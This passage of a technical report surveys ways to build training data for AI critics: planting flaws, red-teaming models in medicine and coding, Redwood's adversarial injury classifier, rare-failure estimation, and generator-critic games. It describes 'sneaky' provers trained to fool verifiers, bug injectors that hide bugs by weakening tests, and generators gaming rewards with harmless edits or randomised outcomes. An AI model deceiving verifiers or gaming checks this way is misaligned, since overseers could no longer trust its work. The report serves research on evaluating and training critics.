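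Keeping only the edits that a critic misses raises the share of harmless ones, because a critic is right to ignore a harmless edit. Suppose 5% of edits are harmless and the critic catches 80% of the real flaws. Among 100 edits, it misses 19 real flaws and ignores the 5 harmless edits, so about 21% of the edits kept are harmless. If the critic catches 95% of the real flaws, the share is about half. Xi and colleagues also discarded errors that the planting model could find again, yet at least 90% of the sampled errors from each model were valid, so few of their edits can have been harmless to begin with. Developers should check for harm both before and after filtering for difficulty.

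### Flaws that were already there

As with flaws planted by people, the original answer may contain an unnoticed natural error, and the critic loses reward for reporting it. Matched pairs double the problem, because editing copies the error into the flawed version, where it is also unlabeled. If severe errors occurred in the original answers at 2.9%, the rate of the safest model in the NOHARM study, 1,000 pairs would contain about 29 of them plus 29 copies, and training would teach the critic to ignore them.

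Pushkar and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They assumed that their original files from GitHub had no vulnerabilities, so a correct report of an existing one would count as a false alarm. Yet they report precision at or near 100% in almost every test, which is surprising for unreviewed code and makes the figures hard to trust.

Farrow and colleagues found a possible sign of the same problem in medical answers. They used a program that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence on each. It flagged the planted error in about 78% of 380 pairs, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. No one had verified the originals, so these flags could mark real errors or be false alarms.

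Before planting anything, developers can check the originals for existing flaws by running several strong critics on them and having experts examine what the critics flag. It also helps to start from better material, such as the papers Xi and colleagues used, which had passed peer review. During training, developers can leave a critic's other comments unscored until someone has checked them, instead of treating every comment that doesn't match the planted flaw as false. But if those comments are never penalized, the critic may learn to make many of them, so developers still need to check a sample.

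### Traces of the edit

A planted flaw may stand out from the surrounding text because a different model wrote it. The edited sentence may be longer than its neighbours, use different punctuation, or fit badly with the next sentence. Pushkar and colleagues list sudden changes of style as a possible weakness of their data but didn't measure these changes. A critic that learned to spot them would do well on planted flaws and fail on natural ones, which have no edit to detect.

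Developers can test for this with a classifier like those used on CriticGPT's data. Harmless edits can then show whether the classifier has detected the flaws or the editing. The model that planted the flaws rewords a sentence similar in length and position to the flawed one, without changing its meaning, and the developer trains a second classifier to separate these answers from untouched ones. If the second classifier is right 80% of the time, the edits leave a trace that a critic could use too. If it does no better than 50% while the first classifier reaches 80%, the first is probably detecting the flaws.

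The harmless edits can then go into the training set as sound examples. *MEDEC* (2024), a collection of 3,848 clinical texts, has a similar safeguard. For part of the collection, annotators took patient stories from medical exam questions and inserted a wrong answer to make the flawed version and the right answer to make the sound one. Both versions contain an insertion, so a critic can't tell which is flawed just by detecting one. A program could use the same method wherever questions come with known wrong answers.

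### Flaws that nobody listed

A list of flaw types limits what the pipeline can plant. Pushkar and colleagues used 25 common types of software weakness, which exclude flaws in an application's own rules, such as who may approve a payment. A longer list doesn't guarantee difficult examples. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, based on 62 categories. Existing models found nearly all the errors in the first version. Good errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, for example deleting the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure.

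A model asked for a type of error doesn't always produce it. Yang and Li (2026), in *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, asked GPT-5 for wrong solutions to 20 science and mathematics questions, with five types of error for each. Inspection showed that 18% of the 100 drafts didn't match the requested type, and the figure was 50% for errors about how the parts of a problem fit together. When GPT-5 judged the drafts, the figures were only 8% and 20%. A developer who relied on GPT-5's judgments could believe that the training set covered a difficult type well when half of the examples for that type didn't match it. People should therefore check a sample of every type, not just of the whole set.

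Xi and colleagues had models extract the main claims of each paper and plant an error that undermined one of them. The error therefore affects something that matters in the paper, and because the method needs no fixed list of errors, it works in fields for which nobody has written one. The best of five models, GPT-5, located 39.1% of the planted errors when allowed ten guesses per paper. But the planting model still chose how to break each claim, and in early trials the models sometimes planted superficial errors until the researchers required conceptual ones. The models also occasionally refused to write false scientific content, which could leave gaps in the dangerous subjects where a critic needs examples.

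Natural errors can reveal some of the types missing from a list of planted flaws. Suppose a developer collects 60 natural errors from incident records and random checks, and 9 fit none of the planted types. The list then misses about 15% of such errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 26%, and the 9 cases suggest types to add. This check misses errors that never reach the records. A developer can estimate how a critic would handle those by leaving one planted type out of training at a time and testing the critic on it. If recall is 80% on the types used in training but 30% on those left out, the critic has mostly learned to detect the specific types it was trained on.

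## Red-teaming a model until it makes the error itself

In red-teaming, the developer chooses only the input, and the model under test writes the whole answer, including the error, which the developer would have chosen if planting a flaw. To elicit a dosing error, a pharmacist might ask for children's doses in cases where the weight is in pounds and the drug comes in several strengths. An ordinary request for a function that accesses files only within one directory is enough to elicit the file-access flaw. The coding benchmark based on 150 real vulnerabilities worked this way.

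The model writes the whole answer, error included, so there is no trace of an edit, and the rest of the text tends to agree with the error. The model may also make mistakes nobody thought to list. But the developer no longer knows in advance where the error is, and has no correct version of the answer to compare it with. The inputs are also unusual by design, which matters because the critic reads them too.

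### Targeted collection

A developer who wants examples of one severe error can proceed in five steps:

1. Name the harm narrowly enough for two experts to agree on whether an answer contains it. "Dangerous advice" is too broad, but "a dose that could kill this patient" is workable.
2. Recruit people who can recognise it.
3. Search for inputs that might produce it, starting with situations where the mistake is easy to make, and sample several answers to each.
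4. Ask someone who didn't write the input to confirm the failure.
5. Add the input, the answer and an explanation of the error to the critic's training data. The explanation then serves as the reference flaw.

Confirming errors takes the most expert time, but experts can reduce it by judging possible actions in advance. For the NOHARM cases, Wu and colleagues collected 12,747 expert annotations of 4,249 possible actions, three per action, which can be reused for any number of models. However, a model may recommend an action that isn't on the list. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to HealthBench, which penalises unsafe advice only if clinicians wrote it down beforehand.

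Another way is to put the error in the input and see whether the model repeats it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) did this with 61 published cases, each with three to six harmful suggestions for what to do next. Clinicians rated the suggestions on the World Health Organization's harm scale, which runs from none to death. A second clinician rated 114 of them, and the researchers kept the more severe rating when the two disagreed. If a model adopts a suggestion, the developer already knows the flaw and its severity. But a critic could learn to find such errors just by matching the answer to the input, so its training data should also include answers that mention the suggestion and reject it.

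### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made an early attempt to remove rare failures by searching for them. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022), a language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A classifier, a simple critic that gives only a score, had to reject any proposal that introduced or worsened a physical injury. The choice of injuries was arbitrary, but people could recognise a failure without special training.

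The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled passages, about 10% of them injurious. Contractors then wrote passages that described an injury but to which the classifier gave a score below 0.05. GPT-3 paraphrased the results to produce more. Finally, contractors edited existing passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and offered replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. Other people labelled everything:

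| Source of training passages | Number | Judged injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

More than half of the handwritten passages failed this check, although the contractors had submitted them as injurious.

The contractors wrote these passages themselves, so the passages count as planted flaws in this report. The errors they elicited came from the classifier. Ziegler and colleagues let the contractors write text that the story model would hardly ever produce, partly for convenience and partly because a future AI system might deliberately try to get past a filter. The second reason matters less for a critic that checks for unintentional mistakes.

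Training on the attacks roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to find a new failure:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Retraining made no measurable difference on ordinary inputs. In a random test set of 100,033 passages, the original classifier and the three retrained ones each missed only two or three of the 2,447 injuries. With so few misses, the test could not have revealed even a halving of the miss rate. An 80% chance of detecting a halving would require a test set large enough for the original classifier to miss about 45 injuries, which at this rate means more than two million labelled passages.

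The classifiers achieved this by rejecting about a quarter of the harmless passages. That is acceptable in a filter, because the story model can generate another sentence. A critic with the same threshold would have flagged about 27,000 of the test passages, only 9% of them correctly.

The Redwood team later said that its first public account had been too positive. In about 40 minutes, one researcher used the tool to write a passage describing a graphic death that the classifier rated 0.1% likely to be injurious. Most of the contractors' examples had been borderline, because their instructions favoured low classifier scores over serious injuries. The team also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise the contractors' passages by telltale signs. It had updated the classifier only once during the work with the tool, and it recommended retraining after each small batch of examples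 so that old tricks would stop working. It also recommended rewarding contractors for the worst failures they could find.

More recent studies ask a working model questions and examine its answers. Some also automate the search for failures or estimate how often they occur.

### Clinicians looking for dangerous advice

Draelos and colleagues put 222 questions to four public chatbots in late 2024. They used questions that people commonly type into a search engine, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever, and added no instructions. Fifteen physicians, who didn't know which chatbot wrote each answer, marked each of the 888 answers acceptable or problematic, scored it from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) and tagged its faults. They tagged an answer as unsafe if acting on part of it could harm the patient.

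Physicians found 21.6% to 43.2% of answers problematic, depending on the chatbot, and 5% to 13% unsafe. This implies between 80 and 100 unsafe answers in total. The rates are for models that are now two years old, but the method still works for collecting examples. Before training on them, a developer would want a second opinion, since only one physician judged each question. The developer would also need a harm rating, because the 1-to-5 score measures quality.

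Most unsafe answers are not severe. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* found 28 of 300 answers about nerve pain caused by diabetes to be unsafe or potentially unsafe, of which 10 were minor, 12 moderate and 6 major. At one major error per 50 answers, finding 500 major errors would require reviewing 25,000 answers. If each review took five minutes, the work would take about 2,100 hours, five times the estimate for planting 500 bugs by hand.

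In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals, who tried to make ChatGPT fail with 376 prompts based on realistic clinical situations. Six medically trained reviewers re-examined the answers. Across four versions of ChatGPT, 20.1% of the 1,504 answers were inappropriate, but only 71 (4.7%) raised a safety problem, while more contained factual errors or bias.

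Researchers can reuse the same prompts when a new model appears. GPT-4o came out after the event, and 20.4% of its answers to the existing prompts were inappropriate. Experts still had to judge the new answers, but nobody had to search for prompts again.

### Automated search

In an automated search, one model proposes inputs, the target model answers them, and a judge model scores the answers for harm. The search keeps the inputs that score highest and uses them as patterns for the next round. Left alone, it tends to return to its first success in slightly different words, so developers add a term that rewards variety. A simple version ranks each input $x$ by

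$$s(y) - \gamma \max_j \mathrm{sim}(x, x_j)$$

where $s(y)$ is the judge's score for the answer $y$, the $x_j$ are the inputs already kept, $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for repetition. Suppose $\gamma$ is 5. A near-copy with a harm score of 9 and a similarity of 0.95 gets 4.25, while a new kind of question with a harm score of 7 and a similarity of 0.2 gets 6. For a critic's training data, the errors need to vary as well as the questions, because a hundred different questions can all elicit the same mistake.

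*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) varied its simulated users with a fixed grid, combining five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and depression, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky action. A model played each of the 30 resulting users in conversations of up to ten turns, and tried to draw a harmful response from the chatbot while staying in character. Testing nine chatbots with three repetitions produced 810 conversations, which another model scored from 1 to 10 on several kinds of risk.

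Twenty-seven clinicians checked the judge's scores and whether the exchanges were realistic. They rated only 1% of 488 exchanges as clearly artificial. The judge's scores correlated with an individual clinician's at 0.49, slightly above the 0.41 between two clinicians. This agreement is good enough to rank conversations for review, but too weak to justify adding them to a training set without reading them. Risk rose as conversations went on, so a critic that sees only the last answer may lack the evidence it needs.

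The result of a search also depends on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average concern score of 1.02, almost the minimum, when Anthropic's own models played the user and the judge. Its score was 1.9 when OpenAI's GPT-5 played both roles. Either GPT-5 elicited more concerning behavior as the user or it was stricter as the judge, and we can't tell which from this comparison. A developer who finds no failures with one attacker should try another before concluding that the model doesn't make the error.

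### Estimating how often a failure occurs

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure doesn't show how probable it is. A critic's developer can use that probability to estimate how many answers the model must generate to yield enough examples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a given input produces the unwanted behaviour the input's elicitation probability. This probability can be small without being zero because a model's answers to the same input vary.

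*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful questions, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once, and to 74.0% at least once when it answered each one 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. If the judge grading the answers wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, those mistakes alone would produce a "failure" on 63% of questions. Olmo's 17.9% is well below that, which suggests that the judge made fewer such mistakes, at least on Olmo's answers.

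Generating 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the alteration:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here $k$ is the number of answers, $P(y_i)$ and $Q(y_i)$ are the probabilities that the ordinary and altered models would write answer $y_i$, and $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 250 of 500 answers are harmful, and each harmful answer was 5,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the ordinary one. The estimate is $250 \times 0.0002 / 500$, or 1 in 10,000. The ordinary model would probably produce no harmful answers in 500 attempts.

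This method matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also produces hundreds of harmful answers, and the ratio $P/Q$ can help to select those that the ordinary model could plausibly have written. However, it requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on single questions and on models that don't reason before answering.

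Jones and colleagues addressed a different question, which is how bad the worst input will be among many more than a developer can test. Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability exceeded by only one input in $n$. They found that for large $n$ it roughly follows

$$-\log p_n = C n^{-\kappa}$$

where $C$ and $\kappa$ are constants fitted to the ten riskiest inputs in a small test. Suppose the riskiest input in 100 produces the error once in 10,000 answers, and the riskiest in 1,000 produces it once in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies $-\log p_n$ by 0.75. The formula predicts a rate of about 1 in 180 for the riskiest input in 10,000 and 1 in 50 for the riskiest in 100,000. The developer can use this to decide whether to keep searching among similar inputs or to try another kind.

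When the researchers used 900 inputs to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is easier than recognising every answer that contains a severe error. The researchers also assumed that the test inputs and the later ones come from the same source.

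Neither method is practical for an outsider studying a closed model if it needs the model's internal values or output probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It searches for increasingly severe behaviour while tracking how rare each level of severity is. If one in ten inputs reaches the first level, and one in ten of those at each level reaches the next, the probability of reaching the fourth is 1 in 10,000. The paper reports estimates from as few as 200 evaluations in tests that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the behaviour tested was excessive use of computing resources, and the probability applies to artificially generated prompts, so it isn't the base rate among real users.

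### When the critic learns to distrust the question

Suppose a developer trains a critic on 1,000 bad answers to red-team prompts and 9,000 good answers to ordinary questions. The critic can label all 10,000 correctly from the prompts alone. A critic that did this would flag good answers to odd questions and miss a tenfold dosing error in an answer to an ordinary one.

A simple test is to ask the critic for verdicts with the answers hidden. If it still separates the two groups, the prompts reveal the labels. As with planted flaws, the developer can then measure paired accuracy on good and bad answers to the same prompt. A critic that uses only the prompt would score 0.5.

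The main remedy is to include safe answers to the same prompts. Chang and colleagues' data would supply many, because of the 376 prompts, 198 produced appropriate answers from every version of ChatGPT and 12 produced only inappropriate ones, which leaves 166 with at least one of each. But a critic trained on these might learn to recognize the version that writes the bad answers. Sampling one model repeatedly avoids this. If a prompt elicits the error 20% of the time, ten answers have an 89% chance of including both safe and bad ones. The developer should keep equal numbers of each per prompt, because if a prompt has nine bad answers and one good one, a critic can still guess the label from the prompt alone and be right nine times out of ten.

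Safe answers to different prompts can make the problem worse. Weilnhammer and colleagues also simulated mentally healthy users, and the chatbots behaved better with them. Those conversations are a useful control for the audit, but if they were the critic's only safe examples, it would learn to associate vulnerable users with bad answers. Safe replies to the same vulnerable users would be better training examples.

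Even when the answers are matched, a critic may learn that refusing is good and giving a dose is bad if the safe answer is a refusal. Many red-team collections are prone to this problem because they are meant to teach models to refuse. *SafeMed-R1* (2026), for example, describes about 10,000 adversarial medical queries, including requests for unauthorised prescriptions, that train a model to recognise intent and refuse under attack. A critic's training data also needs safe answers that give the right dose.

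Ordinary-looking prompts help here because the right response is usually a proper answer, and because they resemble the questions the critic will see in use. They elicit errors less often, although small changes in wording may help. When Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful questions without trying to defeat the safety training, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from 0.02% to 45%. Those questions already asked for something harmful, so it is unclear whether rewording would elicit dosing errors as effectively. To elicit errors such as invented facts, the researchers used leading questions, because typical safe prompts almost never produced such errors.

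None of these studies trained a critic on its paired answers, so only reasoning about the labels supports both remedies. A direct test would be to train one critic with matched safe answers and another with the same number of unmatched ones, then compare their recall on natural errors in answers to ordinary questions.

### Failures cluster where the red team looked

Red teams find errors only in the situations they think to try. *MedRiskEval* (2025) criticises Chang and colleagues' event and a similar workshop for concentrating on the expert's point of view. Clinicians tend to supply the relevant history and use the right terms, whereas the patients' questions that Draelos and colleagues used were short and left out essential context. A critic trained on answers to clinicians' questions may see few that should have asked for more information.

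The errors can also be concentrated in one type. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, three clinicians each rated 90 conversations on five aspects of safety. Of their 322 ratings of "high potential for harm", 144 (45%) were for failing to confirm whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. Collecting more conversations of the same kind would add many more examples of that omission.

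Developers can set quotas for each kind of error and stop paying for a kind once they have enough. They can also have two red teams work separately, then train the critic on one team's findings and test it on the other's. Much lower recall on the second team's errors would suggest that the critic has learned the first team's habits. A grid like that of Weilnhammer and colleagues spreads the effort more evenly, but the search never reaches situations missing from the grid.

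## Training a generator against the critic

A fixed set of planted or elicited flaws gets easier as the critic improves, until the critic learns little from most of them. Adversarial generation trains the generator along with the critic, so that the flaws get harder as the critic improves. OpenAI used a manual version of this when it required that the critic miss a contractor's bug at least once in three tries.

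The loop has five steps:

1. The generator writes a flawed answer, or edits a sound one, and states what the flaw is.
2. An outside check, such as a test suite or an answer key, confirms that the flaw is real.
3. The critic reads the answer, but not the generator's statement, and reports the errors it finds.
4. The critic earns a reward if it catches the flaw, and the generator earns one if the critic misses it.
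5. The developer updates both models and repeats.

In the "/safedir" example, the generator might start with code that checks only how the path begins. Once the critic reliably catches this flaw, the generator is no longer rewarded for it, and training pushes the generator towards other flaws, such as failing to resolve symbolic links.

### The min-max objective

The two models pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

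$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{(y,f)\sim G_\phi(x)}\big[\,h(x,y,f)\,L_\theta(x,y,f)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a task, and $G_\phi$ is the generator with parameters $\phi$, which produces an answer $y$ and a statement $f$ of the flaw in $y$. The check $h$ is 1 if the flaw is real and 0 otherwise. $L_\theta$ is the loss of the critic with parameters $\theta$, and it is high when the critic misses $f$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks and the generator's answers to them. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the expression is the share of the generator's answers that contain a real flaw the critic misses.

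For any critic, the generator searches for the confirmed flaws on which the critic's loss is highest. The developer wants the critic for which this highest loss is as low as possible. The critic also needs a penalty for false alarms on sound answers, or it could achieve a low loss by flagging everything. Nobody can solve this optimization problem exactly for large models, so developers train the two models in turns or at the same time.

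### BugLab

In *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021) built BugLab, an early version of the loop. A selector model chooses an edit to a Python function, and a detector model tries to locate and undo it. The selector can substitute the wrong variable, swap two arguments in a function call, change an operator, or change a fixed value such as 0 or True. One short example function allowed 63 such edits.

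The selector proposes five edits to each function, and the detector trains on the original and the five edited versions. The selector then trains to choose the edit that gave the detector the highest loss.

The researchers compared this with random edits, using the same kind of detector. They tested it on random bugs, on 2,374 real bugs, and on the same real code after its developers had fixed it:

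| Training edits | Random bugs located and repaired | Real bugs located and repaired | Fixed code recognised as sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from a fixed set | 62.4% | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| Random, newly made throughout training | 69.4% | 21.2% | 47.5% |
| Chosen by the selector | 69.6% | 24.2% | 32.9% |

The selector made almost no difference on random bugs but helped the detector repair about 70 more real bugs. The detector also raised more false alarms on fixed code. A second type of detector showed the same pattern. With the selector, it repaired 24.0% of real bugs instead of 20.6%, but recognised only 28.6% of the fixed code as sound instead of 52.5%. On unselected real code, nearly all of the best detector's warnings were false.

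The selector's bugs got harder to repair, but slowly. A detector from a separate training run repaired 64.2% of the bugs the selector produced after half a day of training and 60.5% of those it produced after six and a half days. The mix of bug types also differed from that of real bugs. Swapped arguments made up 23.8% of the selector's bugs but 11.9% of the real ones, and wrong fixed values made up 12.4% compared with 3.7%. Allamanis and colleagues concluded that the selector's bugs were hard to find but not necessarily realistic.

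Some of BugLab's inserted bugs weren't bugs, because it treats every edit as a bug and has no outside check. Python's "find" function returns −1 when it doesn't find the text, and never anything lower, so testing for "equal to −1" and "at most −1" gives the same result. The selector counted such changes as bugs, and the detector learned to "repair" them in correct code.

### Provers trained to mislead

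A prover-verifier game trains one model to write solutions and a smaller one to judge them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used one at OpenAI to make solutions to grade-school maths problems easier to check. They told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover earned one for incorrect solutions that convinced it. A program checked whether each solution was correct by comparing its final answer with the known one. The sneaky prover earned more for any incorrect solution than for any correct one, so it gained nothing by convincing the verifier with a correct solution.

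In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a balanced mixture of solutions from earlier provers. The prover then trains against the new verifier.

The verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds, and the sneaky solutions became subtler. GPT-4 rated more of the individual steps in these solutions as correct, and people working under time pressure judged the solutions less accurately. This suggests that the sneaky prover was doing more than exploiting quirks of one small verifier. However, the verifier is limited as a critic because it scores the whole solution without naming the error, and a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning counts as correct.

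*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) divides the prover's work between a solver, which finds the answer, and a translator, which rewrites the solution to make it easier to check. Kim and Lee gave the correct answer to the sneaky translator, which tries to write convincing false solutions, so that it could avoid that answer without solving the problem. It needed more training steps to find convincing false solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. The models were small, and they didn't test the solutions on people.

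### The Hide and Seek Game

In *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, Zou, Wei and colleagues trained a critic that writes its findings as text. One 4-billion-parameter model plays two roles. "Sneaky" writes a wrong solution to a maths problem, and "Diagnosis" writes a report on the errors in it. A separate model, which doesn't change during training, then uses the report to try to correct the solution.

Each reward multiplies a main term by a smaller bonus. Sneaky is rewarded mainly for a wrong final answer, with a bonus that depends on whether the diagnosis and correction fail. By the published formula, a well-formatted wrong solution earns about 0.99 if both other models fail on it and 0.61 if they catch and correct it, while a right solution earns at most 0.05. Diagnosis earns most of its reward for correctly judging whether the solution is wrong, and the rest if the correction succeeds. This bonus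 encourages useful explanations without anyone having to judge them.

The trained critic's reports helped other models correct Sneaky's errors. GPT-4o corrected 35.6% of them with its own diagnoses and 67.0% with the trained critic's. For DeepSeek V3, the figures were 53.2% and 70.0%. But Diagnosis is given the reference answer, which a critic in ordinary use doesn't have, and its reports may have helped just by pointing towards that answer. The errors also came from the Sneaky it had trained against, so the result is weak evidence about natural errors.

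The clearest evidence for the game is a comparison of three ways to train Sneaky. Five models failed to correct 56.2% of the errors Sneaky produced after training in the full game, 38.5% after it was trained to fool a ready-made reward model, and 27.4% after it was trained only to be wrong.

The reward model gave higher scores to solutions that contained an admission of error or went from correct to incorrect, and 94.6% of the solutions from a generator trained against it had an obvious error of this sort. When Sneaky was trained only to be wrong, 31.9% of its solutions had sound reasoning followed by a different final answer. In the full game, 92.6% had neither defect. These percentages come from only 94 problems, and the ready-made reward model is a weak substitute for the verifier that Kirchner and colleagues retrained each round.

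### Rewarding flaws of useful difficulty

A generator rewarded for every flaw the critic misses may produce flaws that nobody could find. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, where a single 32-billion-parameter model both injects bugs into real software projects and tries to fix them. As the solver, the model repairs the code but writes no critiques. It also sees the tests that its repair must satisfy, so it gets more help than a critic would.

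The injector has to supply the bug, the tests that reveal it, and a change that weakens those tests to hide it. A program then runs several validity checks:

- The tests pass on the original code.
- A minimum number of them fail once the bug is in place.
- Some of the failing tests pass again after the weakening, so the bug really is hidden.
- Every changed file contributes to the bug, meaning that restoring that file alone makes at least one failing test pass.

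The solver attempts each valid bug several times, typically eight. If $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the injector's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails a validity check} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A bug solved once in eight attempts earns 0.775, one solved four times earns 0.1, and one never solved loses 0.8. The injector can't aim for exactly one success, because the number varies by chance. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the average reward is

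$$1 - 1.8p - 1.8(1-p)^8$$

which is highest at $p \approx 0.26$. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2.

Bugs at either extreme teach little because of how this kind of reinforcement learning works. Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of one answer, and each earns +1 for catching the flaw or −1 for missing it. A common method compares each critique with the average of its group and makes the better ones more likely:

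| Critiques that catch the flaw | Average reward | Signal for a catch | Signal for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | +1 | 0 | none to compare |
| 2 of 8 | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 of 8 | −1 | none to compare | 0 |

In the first and last rows, every critique equals the average, so the critic doesn't change.

Penalizing the generator for flaws that the critic never finds could discard the severe errors the critic most needs to learn from. These flaws are a problem only when the critic learns from its own attempts. It can still learn to catch them by imitating a correct critique if the developer has one, as OpenAI did from its contractors. A better rule might be to have a person check the flaws the critic never finds, then train the critic to imitate correct critiques of the real ones.

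The self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set. It did better than training on the same projects with issue descriptions and tests that people had written or curated. The elaborate reward contributed almost nothing, since a version that rewarded the injector only for passing the validity checks did nearly as well. This may be because a single noisy number carries little information about what makes a bug hard. Making new bugs throughout training did matter, as a solver trained only on bugs from earlier runs improved less.

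When a repair failed, the researchers also kept the damaged code as a new bug for the solver. These bugs are useful for critic data and, like Sonwane and colleagues' feature bugs, are unintentional.

### A generator that tries to be right

The generator in *RLAC* (ICLR 2026) instead tries to write a correct answer. If the validator confirms that the answer violates the requirement the critic named, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. Because the generator's errors are unintended, the supply of examples should shrink as it improves, whereas a generator trained to mislead can keep producing them.

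In the main results, an 8-billion-parameter generator raised the share of correct facts in its eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and called the validator 5.7 times as often.

Two further experiments with a smaller model show what the critic and the validator contribute:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
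|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Critic trained alongside the generator | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |
| Fixed critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Validator replaced by random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |

With a fixed critic, the generator achieved the highest share of correct facts partly by stating fewer facts. It also learned to avoid what this critic looked for. Late in training, about 81% of the facts that the fixed critic flagged were correct, compared with about 60% for the critic that kept training. In programming tasks, the share of the fixed critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the share for the critic that kept training stayed above 39%.

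Training with random validator verdicts left the generator slightly worse than no training. Real validators are more accurate than chance, so this is an extreme case, but it confirms that the generator learns nothing useful from the game alone. *RLAC* also reports gains in programming with an imperfect validator. The critic still flagged many correct facts, and these experiments don't measure how well it finds errors in other models' work.

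### Winning without a real flaw

Every successful loop above depends on a source of truth, whether a test suite, an answer key or an encyclopaedia. Without one, the generator can earn its reward by labelling correct text as an error. If it changes a dose from 20 mg to an equally acceptable 25 mg and calls this an overdose, a good critic doesn't flag the change and is scored as having missed an error.

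An imperfect check leaves the same opening. Suppose it wrongly accepts a harmless edit with probability $e$, and the critic misses real flaws with probability $m$. Since a good critic ignores harmless edits, they pay the generator better whenever

$$e > m$$

If the check wrongly accepts 5% of harmless edits and the critic misses 30% of real flaws, the generator's average reward is six times as high for a real flaw as for a harmless edit. Once the critic misses only 2%, the average reward is two and a half times as high for a harmless edit. The check therefore has to improve along with the critic. Training will also push the generator towards the kinds of edit on which the check is weakest. Harmless edits labelled as flaws may partly explain why BugLab's selector made its detectors worse at recognising fixed code, although harder bugs could also have made the detectors more likely to report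 bugs.

The generator can also bury the error in text that is too long or tangled to follow. Zou and colleagues penalised solutions of more than 600 units of length and output that differed too much from the original model's. If the generator edits existing answers, a developer could let it change only a few words. These limits also matter for how well the critic's training transfers to ordinary answers, because learning to decode deliberately confusing text may not make it better at reading them.

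Wei and colleagues describe a more extreme possibility, in which the injector makes the outcome random. If a test passed a quarter of the time whatever the code did, the injector would get nearly the highest available reward and the solver could learn nothing. They present this as a theoretical strategy and don't report that their model used it. The equivalent for a critic would be answers so vague that its verdict is random.

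Quirks of a single critic are easier to address. In BugLab, separately trained detectors made confident false reports in different places, which suggests that many quirks are specific to one training run. A developer could train several critics and reward the generator based on how many miss the flaw. This would not fix weaknesses that all the critics share.

### Collapse onto a few kinds of flaw

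Even when every flaw is real, the generator may converge on whichever kind is rewarded most. Wei and colleagues found that an injector told only to introduce bugs mostly made one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and combining this with reversing past changes to the project worked best.

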